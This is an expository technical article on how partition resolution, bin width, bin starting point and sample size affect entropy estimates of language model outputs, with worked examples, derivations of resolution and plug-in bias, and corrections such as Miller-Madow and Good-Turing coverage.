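# How bin width and clustering resolution affect entropy measures of language model outputs

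## What an entropy of sampled outputs measures

A large language model can give different answers to the same question. Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to study communication, expresses in one number how much those answers vary. To compute it, a researcher sends the same prompt to the model many times, sorts the replies into groups, and puts each group's share of the replies into Shannon's formula. The entropy is zero if every reply lands in one group, and it rises as the replies spread more evenly over more groups. It also depends on how finely the researcher divides the replies, which causes most of the problems with published figures.

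Replies vary because of the way a model writes. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure then picks one. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedures in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Temperature sampling draws a token at random, after a temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The new token is added to the text and the step repeats, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Under random sampling, each call draws one answer from the distribution over all possible answers. There are far too many possible answers to list, so researchers usually sample answers instead of calculating the full distribution.

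### Why researchers want one number for spread

Many requests have more than one good answer, and output diversity is the spread of a model's answers to such a request. Mode collapse occurs when a model returns few distinct outputs even though many would be acceptable. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, give the example of a user who asks for several holiday destinations and gets variations on the same few ideas. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeatedly asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes produced only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know many others.

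In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to "pick a word", up to eight times each. "Serendipity" made up 46% of the 816 answers, which contained 122 distinct words. These figures pool answers across models, so they describe the models as a group rather than any one model. A model that answered "lantern" every time would add variety to the pool even though its own answers never varied.

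Reading answers one by one does not reveal mode collapse. If a model gives Euclid's proof every time, each answer is still a good proof. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, which can push a model towards a low-entropy distribution over a small region of outputs while every output keeps scoring well. Mode collapse is a defect of the set of answers, so any measure of it has to take the whole set as input.

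Spread among sampled answers is a warning sign when a question has one right answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) try to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring, incorrect one. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question and treat differences in meaning among them as a sign of uncertainty. The method cannot detect an error when a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time, because the entropy is then zero. For this reason, Liang and colleagues define uncertainty only as dispersion and distinguish it from confidence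 that an answer is correct.

### Partition, entropy and effective number

A partition is a division of all possible outputs into non-overlapping classes, so that each output belongs to exactly one. The classes may be bins on a number line or clusters of texts, and the resolution of a partition is how fine they are. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs in it. Writing pₖ for the probability of class k, the discrete entropy of the partition is

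H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where the sum runs over the classes and an empty class contributes nothing. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. (Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) For K classes, H lies between 0, when one class holds all the probability, and ln K, when all K are equally likely.

The true probabilities are usually unknown. If nₖ of N sampled answers fall in class k, the simplest remedy is to use the observed shares in their place, which gives the plug-in estimate:

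Ĥ = −Σ (nₖ/N) ln (nₖ/N)

An estimator is any function of the data that approximates a property of the distribution behind the data (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, 2022). The plug-in estimate is one of several estimators of entropy, and on average it underestimates the true value.

Entropy in nats is hard to interpret, so many authors report the effective number, exp(H), which is the number of equally likely classes that would have the same entropy. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, prefer it to entropy because a model with twice the effective number is, in effect, twice as diverse. Percentage changes in entropy can't be read this way and can mislead. For example, the weight-adjustment method in *CreativityNeuro* (2026) raised the entropy of the words models produced on a word-association test by 0.59 nats,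 or 10%, but the effective vocabulary grew by about 80%, since exp(0.59) is 1.80.

Some figures called an "effective number" come from other formulas. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) divides one by the sum of the squared shares, which gives more weight to the common classes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses graded similarities between texts, with no classes. On that measure, batches of 16 answers from the Olmo 3 models had about 3.4 effective outputs before post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, and about 1.8 after it.

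### One sample, three partitions

Suppose a model answers the request "suggest a hot drink" ten times. Five answers recommend coffee, three green tea and two black tea, and no two use the same wording. With one class per drink, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and

Ĥ = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats.

Treating green and black tea as one drink merges the last two classes and gives an entropy of 0.69, while counting every wording separately gives ln 10, or 2.30.

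| Partition | Class counts | Plug-in entropy (nats) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee / tea | 5, 5 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Coffee / green tea / black tea | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| Every wording separate | ten classes of 1 | 2.30 | 10.0 |

The ten answers are the same in every row, but changing the partition raises the effective number from 2 to 10. Every row is calculated correctly, so which one to use depends on the purpose of the measurement. A café planning its stock might care about kinds of tea, and a study of prose style might care about wording.

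*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example of the same effect, using probabilities instead of counts. A model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy is 0.94 nats if these count as three different answers, and 0.33 nats if the two that mean Paris are grouped together.

### Numbers, meanings and points in space

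How researchers partition outputs depends on the kind of output. Most published work deals with numerical answers, texts grouped by meaning, or texts placed as points in an embedding space.

Whole numbers are the easy case, because each integer can be its own class. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, for a random integer from 1 to 100, and 78% of 200 calls returned 42. Whatever the remaining answers were, the plug-in entropy of that sample cannot exceed 1.36 nats, compared with ln 100, or 4.61 nats, for a uniform choice. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, avoids sampling error by calculating each integer's probability directly from the model. The calculation takes the probability of each standard spelling, with and without a leading space, multiplies it by the probability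 that the model stops there, and adds the results. Ansari then reports the entropy deficit, which is ln N minus the entropy, where N is the number of integers the model can choose from.

Decimals are harder. Effenberger (2013), in *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience*, compares discrete outcomes to grains of sand, which one can separate and count, and continuous outcomes to dough, which one cannot. The usual description of a continuous quantity is a density: a curve f(x) whose area over any interval is the probability of landing in that interval. A histogram estimates the density by cutting the line into bins, commonly of equal width w, and drawing over each bin a bar of height nₖ/(Nw), so that the areas of the bars add up to 1. The density has an entropy of its own, the differential entropy:

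h(f) = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx

Putting the histogram's heights into this formula gives Ĥ + ln w, where Ĥ is the plug-in entropy of the bin counts and w is the bin width. Because of the ln w term, wider bins raise this estimate of the differential entropy even though they lower Ĥ.

Differential entropy also depends on the unit of measurement and can be negative. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random decimal between 0 and 1, the answers clustered around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.11. A normal density with that standard deviation has a differential entropy of −0.79 nats, compared with 0 for a uniform density between 0 and 1. Expressing the same decimals as percentages changes −0.79 to 3.82, although the model's behaviour is the same. Notation can be misleading about which entropy is meant. Kuhn and colleagues first write the entropy of a model's output as an integral, but texts are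 discrete, and they then compute a sum over classes.

Texts can't be binned along a number line, so they are grouped by meaning: "10 cents" and "$0.10" differ in form but give the same answer. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) reduce the many methods for measuring semantic uncertainty to a common template: sample several answers, compare them in pairs, and turn the comparisons into a single score. When that score is the entropy of the resulting groups, it is called semantic entropy. The comparison relies on an equivalence test, which is the model, threshold or human judgement used to decide whether two outputs belong together. Kuhn and colleagues group two answers if each implies the other, while Zhang and colleagues group them if a user who had seen one would gain little from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot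 but different character names belong together under Zhang and colleagues' test, but probably not under Kuhn and colleagues'.

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained model assigns to a text. The numbers place the text at a point in space, and texts with similar content tend to lie close together. The encoder that Hoche and colleagues train averages its internal vectors for the tokens of a text and scales the result to length one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to the request "Write a metaphor about time" and reduced the embeddings to two dimensions for plotting. Two regions stood out, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". If those two regions were the classes, the entropy of the 1,250 answers could be at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however much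 the river metaphors varied. In clustering methods, a setting controls where such boundaries fall. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses a distance threshold, where low values require strict agreement and high values allow broad groups.

### Three choices behind a reported figure

Every entropy of sampled outputs depends on a partition, a sample size and an estimator. It helps to consider these separately because fixing a problem with one does not fix problems with the others.

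Sampling more answers does not correct an unsuitable partition. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Their clustering put the year and the full date in separate classes, so the entropy wrongly indicated a confabulation, and more samples would only have measured this irrelevant difference more precisely.

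Too small a sample distorts the entropy estimate even when the partition is right. The plug-in estimate from N answers cannot exceed ln N, so ten answers give at most 2.30 nats even if the model could give thousands of equally likely answers. Equal sample sizes do not make a comparison between models fair. Wright and colleagues point out that the same number of samples may capture nearly all of a narrow model's claims but miss many of a broad model's rarer ones, which makes the two models look more alike than they are.

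Two researchers can also use the same partition and the same answers and still report different figures. Some estimate the probability of a class from counts, while others, as in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), add up the probabilities that the model assigned to the texts in the class. Some also rescale the result. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, which is meant to make results from different sample sizes comparable. For the ten drinks, that gives 1.03/2.30, or 0.45. A hundred answers in the same proportions would still have an entropy of 1.03 nats, but the rescaled figure would be 0.22, and a reader who saw only the rescaled figures would wrongly conclude that the spread had halved.

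### Token-level entropy is a different quantity

Papers on language models also report token entropy, which is the entropy of the model's probabilities over its vocabulary at each generation step. The average over the steps measures how uncertain the choice of the next token was. The classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, so researchers don't have to decide which whole answers count as the same.

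Token-level entropy can be high even when a model is quite certain of the answer. As Kuhn and colleagues observe, a model may be uncertain whether to write "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital", but both give the same answer. Raising token-level entropy also does not reliably make the answers more varied. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) raised the temperature of aligned models, those trained further to behave as assistants, until their token-level entropy at least matched that of the base model. Their random integers were still further from uniform, and much of the added randomness produced outputs that were not valid numbers. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that higher entropy per token goes with greater diversity of meaning, but the relationship was nearly three times as steep in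 fine-tuned models, so the same increase in entropy can correspond to different increases in diversity.

Token probabilities carry information that grouping answers discards. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has zero entropy over its answers, but it may assign a low probability to the words it produced. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* gives this as a reason to measure both answer entropy and token probabilities.

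*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) uses "token entropy" in another sense, calculating it from how often each token occurs within a single generated text. This measures how repetitive the text is. A model that returned the same paragraph to every call would score high if the paragraph had a varied vocabulary, even though the entropy across its answers would be zero.

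## Which way the number moves when bins widen

Wider bins lower the discrete entropy but raise the histogram estimate of differential entropy. Both effects follow from the chain rule. Authors often call both quantities "entropy", so readers can easily misjudge which way a published value would move.

### Merging classes never raises discrete entropy

Take a fine partition and merge some of its classes to make a coarser one, so that every fine class j lies inside exactly one coarse class k. Write pⱼ for the probability of the fine class and Pₖ for that of the coarse class, which is the sum of the pⱼ inside it. Since pⱼ equals Pₖ times (pⱼ/Pₖ), its logarithm splits in two:

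−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ = −Σ pⱼ ln Pₖ − Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/Pₖ)

Adding up the fine classes within each coarse class turns the first term on the right into −Σ Pₖ ln Pₖ, the entropy of the coarse partition. The other term is a conditional entropy, which lecture notes from MIT define as the entropy of one variable given the value of another, averaged over those values. Here it is the entropy of the split inside each coarse class, averaged with the weights Pₖ. So

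H(fine) = H(coarse) + H(fine given coarse)

The last term cannot be negative, so merging classes never raises discrete entropy. Merging leaves the entropy unchanged only if each merged class contains at most one occupied fine class.

The ten hot drinks from the previous section show the arithmetic. Five answers are coffee and five are tea, so the two-class partition has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The tea answers split into three green and two black, and this split has an entropy of 0.67 nats. Because tea makes up half of the answers, splitting it adds half of 0.67, or 0.34, which brings the entropy of the three-class partition to 1.03 nats.

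The proof also holds when the probabilities are the observed shares in a sample rather than the true values. So for a fixed set of answers, merging classes cannot raise the plug-in estimate, however small the sample.

The proof requires the partitions to be nested, meaning that each wide bin is made up of whole narrow ones. Suppose a model is asked for a decimal and answers 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. If bins start at zero, a width of 0.2 puts both answers in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6, and the entropy is zero. A width of 0.5 separates them, and the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. The wider bins can give the higher entropy because 0.5 is not a multiple of 0.2, so the partitions are not nested. Doubling the width from the same starting point always produces nested bins, so it never raises the entropy.

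### Each halving of the width adds about ln 2

For a smooth density f cut into bins of width w, the chain rule gives the direction of the change, and a short calculation gives its size. Another set of MIT lecture notes starts from the fact that somewhere in each bin there is a point xₖ where the density equals its average over the bin. The probability of the bin is then exactly f(xₖ)w, and

H = −Σ f(xₖ)w ln[f(xₖ)w] = −Σ w f(xₖ) ln f(xₖ) − ln w

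because the bin probabilities add up to 1. The remaining sum is the area of a row of rectangles of width w under the curve −f ln f. As the bins narrow, that area approaches the integral that defines the differential entropy h, which leaves

H ≈ h − ln w

Halving the bin width adds about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the entropy, and making the bins ten times narrower adds about 2.30 nats. If the density is nearly flat across a bin, an answer in that bin is almost equally likely to fall in either half, so specifying which half takes almost ln 2 nats of extra information. For a smooth density, the entropy grows without limit as the bins narrow.

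The University of Cambridge's *3F1 Information Theory Course* (2025) interprets ln w as the differential entropy of a uniform density of width w. If every position within a bin is equally likely, h is therefore the entropy of the bin, H, plus the entropy of the position within it, ln w. The course also explains that h is called "differential" because it is the difference between H and −ln w, the discrete entropy of a uniform density on an interval of length 1 cut into the same bins.

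Bin width can have a large effect on the reported entropy. If the random decimals that Jang and colleagues collected, which had a standard deviation of 0.11, were normally distributed, their discrete entropy would be 3.82 nats with bins of width 0.01 and 1.55 nats with bins of width 0.1. The effective number for the same answers would be about 45 with the narrower bins and 4.7 with the wider ones.

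The approximation fails once the bins are narrower than the rounding of the answers. If a model writes only two decimal places, bins of width 0.01 can already give each possible answer its own bin, and halving the width then leaves H unchanged.

### Why wide bins raise the density estimate

The ln w term in the histogram estimate, H + ln w, only approximately cancels the effect of bin width. Merging m narrow bins into each wide one raises ln w by exactly ln m. It lowers H by the conditional entropy of the narrow bins given the wide ones, which is at most ln m because each wide bin has m parts. The estimate therefore rises, unless the probability is spread evenly over the parts of every occupied wide bin, in which case it stays the same.

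The error arises because a histogram replaces the density inside each bin with its average. Gupta, Ehsani and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Accurate Probabilistic Estimates of One-D Entropy from Equiprobable Random Samples*, point out that a flat density has the highest entropy possible on a given interval, so every flattened piece shifts the estimate upwards. Moddemeijer (1989), in *On Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information of Continuous Distributions*, separated this resolution bias from sampling bias, which fades as the sample grows. Resolution bias depends only on the density and the bins, so a larger sample does not reduce it.

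The size of the bias can be worked out in a few steps. Let f̄ be the flattened density, equal to pₖ/w throughout bin k. Since f̄ is constant within each bin, H + ln w equals −∫ f ln f̄ dx, and subtracting h gives

resolution bias = ∫ f ln(f/f̄) dx

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the flattened density from the true one, a standard measure of mismatch that is never negative. Now treat f as a straight line within each bin, so that f = f̄ + f′(x − c), where c is the centre of the bin and f′ is the slope. Write ε for the relative deviation f′(x − c)/f̄. For small ε,

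f ln(f/f̄) = f̄(1 + ε) ln(1 + ε) ≈ f̄(ε + ε²/2)

The ε term cancels over the bin, because the line lies as far above the average on one side as below it on the other. The squared term remains. The integral of (x − c)² over a bin is w³/12, so each bin contributes (f′²/2f̄)(w³/12), which is w times (w²/24)(f′²/f̄). Adding up the bins gives

resolution bias ≈ (w²/24) ∫ f′(x)²/f(x) dx

Moddemeijer reached this expression through a similar expansion, and Hall and Morton (1993), in *On the Estimation of Entropy*, give the same coefficient of 1/24. Their signs are reversed because they estimate the negative of the entropy. The bias is largest for steep densities. For a normal density with standard deviation σ, the integral is 1/σ², so the bias is about (w/σ)²/24. Halving the width cuts the bias to a quarter, and it stays below 0.01 nats when the bins are narrower than about half a standard deviation.

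Gupta and colleagues also calculated this bias directly, using exact bin probabilities and no sampling. For normal, exponential and log-normal densities, it fell towards zero as they added equal-width bins, and it was below 1% with 100 bins or more. They then repeated the calculation with samples of 100 to 5,000 draws. With few bins the estimate was still too high, but as the number of bins grew it fell below the true value, because sampling bias outweighed the bias from binning. An estimate of differential entropy below the true value therefore doesn't contradict the direction the theory predicts. Narrowing the bins lowered the estimate throughout, and with a limited sample the estimate can fall past the true value.

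### A standard normal density at four widths

The standard normal density, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is a convenient test because its differential entropy is known exactly, h = ½ ln(2πe), or 1.419 nats. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to draw numbers from 15 distributions, including this one. The table gives the entropies that a perfect sampler would approach with unlimited draws, so any difference from 1.419 in the third column is resolution bias.

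| Bin width | Discrete entropy H | H + ln(width) | Excess over h | Formula: width²/24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.722 | 1.419 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 2.122 | 1.429 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1.459 | 1.459 | 0.040 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.860–0.879 | 1.553–1.572 | 0.135–0.153 | 0.167 |

The discrete entropy falls by more than 2.8 nats from the narrowest bins to the widest, while the corrected estimate rises by about 0.15. Adding the logarithm of the bin width therefore removes most of the dependence on width. Halving the width from 1 to 0.5 raises the discrete entropy by 0.66 nats, a little less than ln 2, because the density is not quite flat across a bin one standard deviation wide.

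At width 1 the two columns agree because ln 1 is zero. They also agree for whole-number answers when each integer has its own class, so in that case it makes no numerical difference which entropy an author computed.

At width 2 the formula overshoots, because a straight line no longer describes the density within a bin. Moddemeijer found the same limit in simulations with pairs of related normal variables. The bias correction worked well except when the histogram had only four cells along each axis, each 1.5 standard deviations wide, and the variables were strongly related. With a single bin of width 10 centred on zero, H is practically zero and the corrected estimate is ln 10, or 2.30. This is the entropy of a uniform density ten units wide, and it no longer depends on the shape of the original density.

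### Where the bins start

The last row of the table contains ranges because a histogram needs a starting point as well as a bin width, as Watts and Crow (2022) note in *The Shannon Entropy of a Histogram*. Suppose the standard normal is divided into bins of width 2. If an edge falls at zero, the two central bins hold 0.477 of the probability each, the outer bins hold little, and the entropy is 0.879. If a bin is centred on zero, it holds 0.683, its neighbours hold 0.157 each, and the entropy is 0.860. Neither partition can be made by merging bins of the other, so the chain rule does not determine which has the higher entropy.

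For a smooth density, the effect of where the bins start disappears quickly as the bins narrow. At width 1, the same shift in starting point changes the entropy by less than 0.001 nats. Hall and Morton allow the bins to start anywhere, and the starting point does not appear in the leading terms of the error in their entropy estimate.

A result from data compression gives the average entropy over all bin starting points. Engineers sometimes round a signal to a grid shifted by a random amount. *Algorithms for the Communication of Samples* (2021) explains that rounding to the shifted grid and then undoing the shift has the same effect as adding uniform noise one bin wide. *Stabilizing Error Correction Codes for Control over Erasure Channels* (2021) uses the related result that the entropy of the rounded value, given the shift, equals the mutual information between the original signal and the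 noisy one (how much one reveals about the other). For a signal X and noise U, this mutual information is h(X + U) − ln w, where h is differential entropy and w is the bin width. So H + ln w, averaged over starting points, is exactly h(X + U).

So binning affects the estimate as blurring the data would, which also explains why wide bins raise it. The same result accounts for the last row of the table. Uniform noise of width 2 has a variance of 2²/12, or 1/3, which raises the total variance from 1 to 4/3. The blurred density is very nearly normal, and a normal density with that variance has an entropy of 1.563 nats, in the middle of the range from 1.553 to 1.572.

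Language model outputs are often far from smoothly distributed, and then where the bins start can change the entropy a great deal. In the earlier example of a model that answers 0.49 or 0.51, bins of width 0.2 starting at 0 give an entropy of zero, but bins of the same width starting at 0.1 have an edge at 0.5 and give 0.69 nats. Models favour particular numbers, as GPT-4o did with 42, so an edge between two favourites can change the result more than a moderate change of width. Authors who bin numerical answers should state where the bins start and which bin takes a value that lies exactly on an edge. They can also repeat the calculation with several starting points without collecting new answers from the model.

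### Checking a published figure

To compare two entropies, a reader needs to know whether each is discrete or differential and whether its calculation added the logarithm of the bin width. A value below zero or above the logarithm of the number of bins cannot be a discrete entropy and is usually a differential one. A value between those limits could be either, and the reader can tell which only from the formula or the code.

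Leaving out the logarithm of the bin width can make the histogram method appear to fail. In *Chapter 4, Gaussian Entropy*, a worked example published online, Murrell (2019) draws 10,000 values from a normal density with a standard deviation of 0.25 and computes an entropy "naively" from the histogram counts. The result is 1.664 nats, while the exact differential entropy is 0.033. The counts imply bins of width 0.2, and adding ln 0.2 to the result gives 0.054, so the missing logarithm accounts for almost all of the apparent error. The remaining excess is 0.021, close to the 0.027 that the formula for resolution bias predicts at this width.

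The mistake is easy to make in SciPy, a scientific library for Python, because its `entropy` function rescales its input to sum to 1. If a user passes it the heights of a density histogram with equal bins, it returns the discrete entropy without warning that the bin widths have dropped out. The forum user arash, in *Why estimating Shannon entropy with histogram doesn't converge?*, did this with samples from a normal density and found that the estimate moved away from the theoretical value as the sample grew. The code used one bin for every 20 draws, so going from 100 draws to a million raised the number of bins from 5 to 50,000, and the discrete entropy rose as the bins narrowed. SciPy's separate `differential_entropy` function takes the raw sample instead of a histogram.

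If two papers report discrete entropies of the same kind of numerical answer at different bin widths, adding ln w to each makes them comparable, apart from the effects of resolution and sampling bias, provided the widths are in the same unit. Labels have no width, so this correction does not apply to them. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asks a language model to label generated stories in eight categories, including genre, location and main character, and averages the entropies of the labels. The chain rule still applies here, so a labeller that wrote "Europe" for every story set in Paris or Rome could lower the location entropy but not raise it. To interpret these entropies, a reader needs the list of labels, or at least the instructions that produced it.

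Zhao and colleagues report a Kullback–Leibler divergence between histograms of a model's answers and a target distribution. When both histograms use the same bins, the widths cancel, so the divergence has no missing log-width term. Merging bins can still lower the divergence but never raise it, so a model can look closer to its target than it would with narrower bins. For continuous distributions, they also use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of answers below each value. It needs no bins, so the width and starting point of a histogram can't affect the result. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) bases its main score on this test. It compares 100 answers per task with 10,000 reference draws on 448 tasks, and no model passed on more than 40% of them.

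Some papers give the number of bins but not their width. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) measures entropy in a model's internal vectors by dividing each dimension into equal bins between the smallest and largest observed values. It computes the entropy from the counts, applies the Miller-Madow correction and averages over dimensions. The result is a discrete entropy whose bin width depends on the range of the data. If the values in one dimension look roughly standard normal and run from −3 to 3, twelve bins are each 0.5 wide and the entropy is about 2.1 nats. Adding a single value at 9 doubles the range and the bin width, which lowers the entropy to about 1.5 nats even though the other values are unchanged. A reader needs the observed range as well as the number of bins to convert such a figure or compare it with one from another model.

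## Correcting for too few samples

The table for the standard normal density assumed unlimited draws. Studies of semantic entropy usually sample about ten answers per question, which makes the plug-in estimate too low on average. This bias grows as the partition becomes finer. Statisticians have been proposing corrections since the 1950s. These corrections help when some answers share a class, but when every answer is different, the sample provides little of the information most of them need.

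### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability, so the true entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If a researcher samples it twice, the two answers will match half the time, giving a plug-in entropy of zero. The other half of the time they will differ, giving 0.69. The average is 0.35, half the true value. Each answer's observed share still averages 0.5 over many repetitions, which is correct. The error arises because the shares fluctuate and the entropy formula is curved.

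Jensen's inequality shows that the plug-in estimate is, on average, no higher than the true entropy. The curve −x ln x bends downwards, so the average of its heights at several points is never more than its height at the average point. The observed share of a class, p̂ₖ, averages to the true probability pₖ, so −p̂ₖ ln p̂ₖ averages to at most −pₖ ln pₖ, and summing over the classes gives the result. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) points out that the average estimate equals the true entropy only if one class holds all the probability. Otherwise the bias is negative, and it shrinks with every answer added to the sample.

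Arora and colleagues derive the approximate size of the bias by splitting the plug-in estimate in two:

Ĥ = −Σ p̂ₖ ln pₖ − Σ p̂ₖ ln(p̂ₖ/pₖ)

The first term on the right averages to exactly H, because p̂ₖ averages to pₖ. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed shares and the true probabilities, and the bias is minus its average. When the shares are close to the probabilities, this divergence is approximately

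Σ (p̂ₖ − pₖ)²/(2pₖ)

With N answers, the average of (p̂ₖ − pₖ)² is pₖ(1 − pₖ)/N, so each class contributes (1 − pₖ)/(2N). The probabilities add up to 1, so K classes together contribute (K − 1)/(2N), and

bias ≈ −(K − 1)/(2N)

To this order, the bias depends on how many classes have non-zero probability but not on the probabilities themselves. If a model has two equally likely answers and is sampled ten times, the formula gives a bias of −0.050 nats, and the exact bias is −0.053. With only two samples, the formula gives −0.25 and the exact bias is −0.35, so the approximation is poor. Paninski also proved that, for any sample size, the size of the bias is at most ln(1 + (K − 1)/N), which is 0.41 nats for two samples.

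The formula also implies that keeping the bias below 0.05 nats takes roughly 10(K − 1) answers, which is 10 for two classes and 990 for 100 classes.

### The Miller-Madow correction

The Miller-Madow correction, named after George Miller and William Madow, adds the expected shortfall back:

Ĥ + (K − 1)/(2N)

Arora and colleagues define K in the formula as the true number of classes, which researchers rarely know when the outputs are free text. The usual practice is to count only the occupied classes, meaning those with at least one answer, as Hausser and Strimmer (2008) do in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*.

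Knowing the true number of classes would not always help. With ten answers and 100 classes, the correction would add 4.95 nats, which is more than the maximum possible entropy of 100 classes (4.61 nats). The correction assumes that the observed shares are close to the true probabilities, and ten answers are too few for that with 100 classes.

A fixed list of permitted answers does not determine K either, because a model may never use most of them. Jang and colleagues collected 200 integers from GPT-4o, and 156 of them were 42. Setting K to 100 adds 0.25 nats to the entropy estimate. The other 44 replies could occupy at most 44 more classes, so setting K to the number of occupied classes adds at most 0.11 nats. If the model gives most integers almost no probability, the smaller correction is more accurate.

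The correction is meant to be right on average, but it can overshoot for a particular sample. The ten hot drinks, in classes of five, three and two, have a plug-in entropy of 1.03 nats. Miller-Madow adds 2/20, which gives 1.13, slightly above the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Either the sample missed a fourth kind of drink or the corrected figure is too high, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

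### A ceiling set by the sample size

The plug-in estimate from N answers cannot exceed ln N, and the Miller-Madow correction raises that limit by less than half a nat. The correction based on occupied classes is largest when all N answers fall in different classes, where it adds (N − 1)/(2N). For example, ten answers in ten different classes give an estimate of 2.30 nats, corrected to 2.75. If the model has 100 equally likely classes, the true entropy is 4.61 nats, yet ten answers all fall in different classes 63% of the time.

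The next table shows the average result of sampling ten answers from models with different numbers of equally likely classes. All entropies are in nats.

| Number of classes | True entropy | Average plug-in estimate | Average with Miller-Madow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.77 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.24 | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 2.30 | 2.74 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of classes adds 2.30 nats to the true entropy. But the plug-in estimate rises by only 0.06 nats between 100 and 1,000 classes, because nearly every sample already consists of ten different answers. If a researcher keeps refining the partition without collecting more answers, the estimate eventually depends only on N, the number of answers in the sample.

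The same thing happens with bins on a number line. Once each of the N answers is in its own bin, the plug-in entropy Ĥ stays at ln N. The histogram estimate of differential entropy, Ĥ + ln w, then drops by ln 2 each time the bin width w is halved, so it falls without limit whatever the true density.

Another general method, the jackknife, recomputes the estimate with each answer left out in turn and uses the change to predict the remaining bias. For ten answers that each fall in a different class, it gives 3.25 nats. Paninski showed that in extremely small samples, Miller-Madow recovers only half a nat of the missing entropy and the jackknife recovers one nat.

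Repeating the experiment does not reveal that the sample is too small. With 1,000 equally likely classes, about 96% of ten-answer samples give exactly ln 10, so the results look stable even though they are 4.6 nats too low. Paninski warns that standard confidence intervals drastically underestimate the error for this reason. Recomputing the entropy from random halves of the sample is a more useful check. If the full sample gives a clearly higher value than the halves, the sample is too small for the partition. For example, ten different answers give 2.30 nats and any five of them give 1.61, so ten answers are too few.

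More sophisticated estimators need fewer answers, but the reduction is limited. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (Jiao, Venkat and colleagues, 2014) shows that the plug-in estimate needs many more samples than classes in the worst case, whereas the number needed by the best estimators grows as K/ln K, where K is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes, ln K is about 7. *Estimating Entropy on Bins Given Fewer Than Samples* (Paninski, 2004) proved that accurate estimates are possible with fewer samples than classes, but only if both numbers are large. The earlier paper had shown that no estimator is reliable for every distribution if the sample grows only as fast as, say, the square root of the number of classes. Ten answers to an open-ended request are far too few for these results to guarantee an accurate estimate.

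### Estimating what the sample missed

Counting occupied classes ignores a useful clue, which is how many of them contain a single answer. If most classes in a sample are singletons, the next answer will probably be new as well. I. J. Good and Alan Turing turned this into an estimate of coverage, the total probability of the classes that have appeared in the sample:

C = 1 − f₁/N

Here f₁ is the number of singletons. If we remove one answer, its class is missing from the other N − 1 only if that answer was a singleton. So f₁/N is the share of answers whose class doesn't appear among the others, and it estimates the chance that the next answer will belong to a new class.

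The Good-Turing estimate of coverage is about right on average but noisy. The University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* describes five simulations, each drawing 100 integers between 1 and 1,000. The samples contained between 92 and 98 different integers, so they covered just under 10% of the probability. Between 84 and 96 integers appeared only once in each sample, so the Good-Turing estimates ranged from 4% to 16% and averaged 10%.

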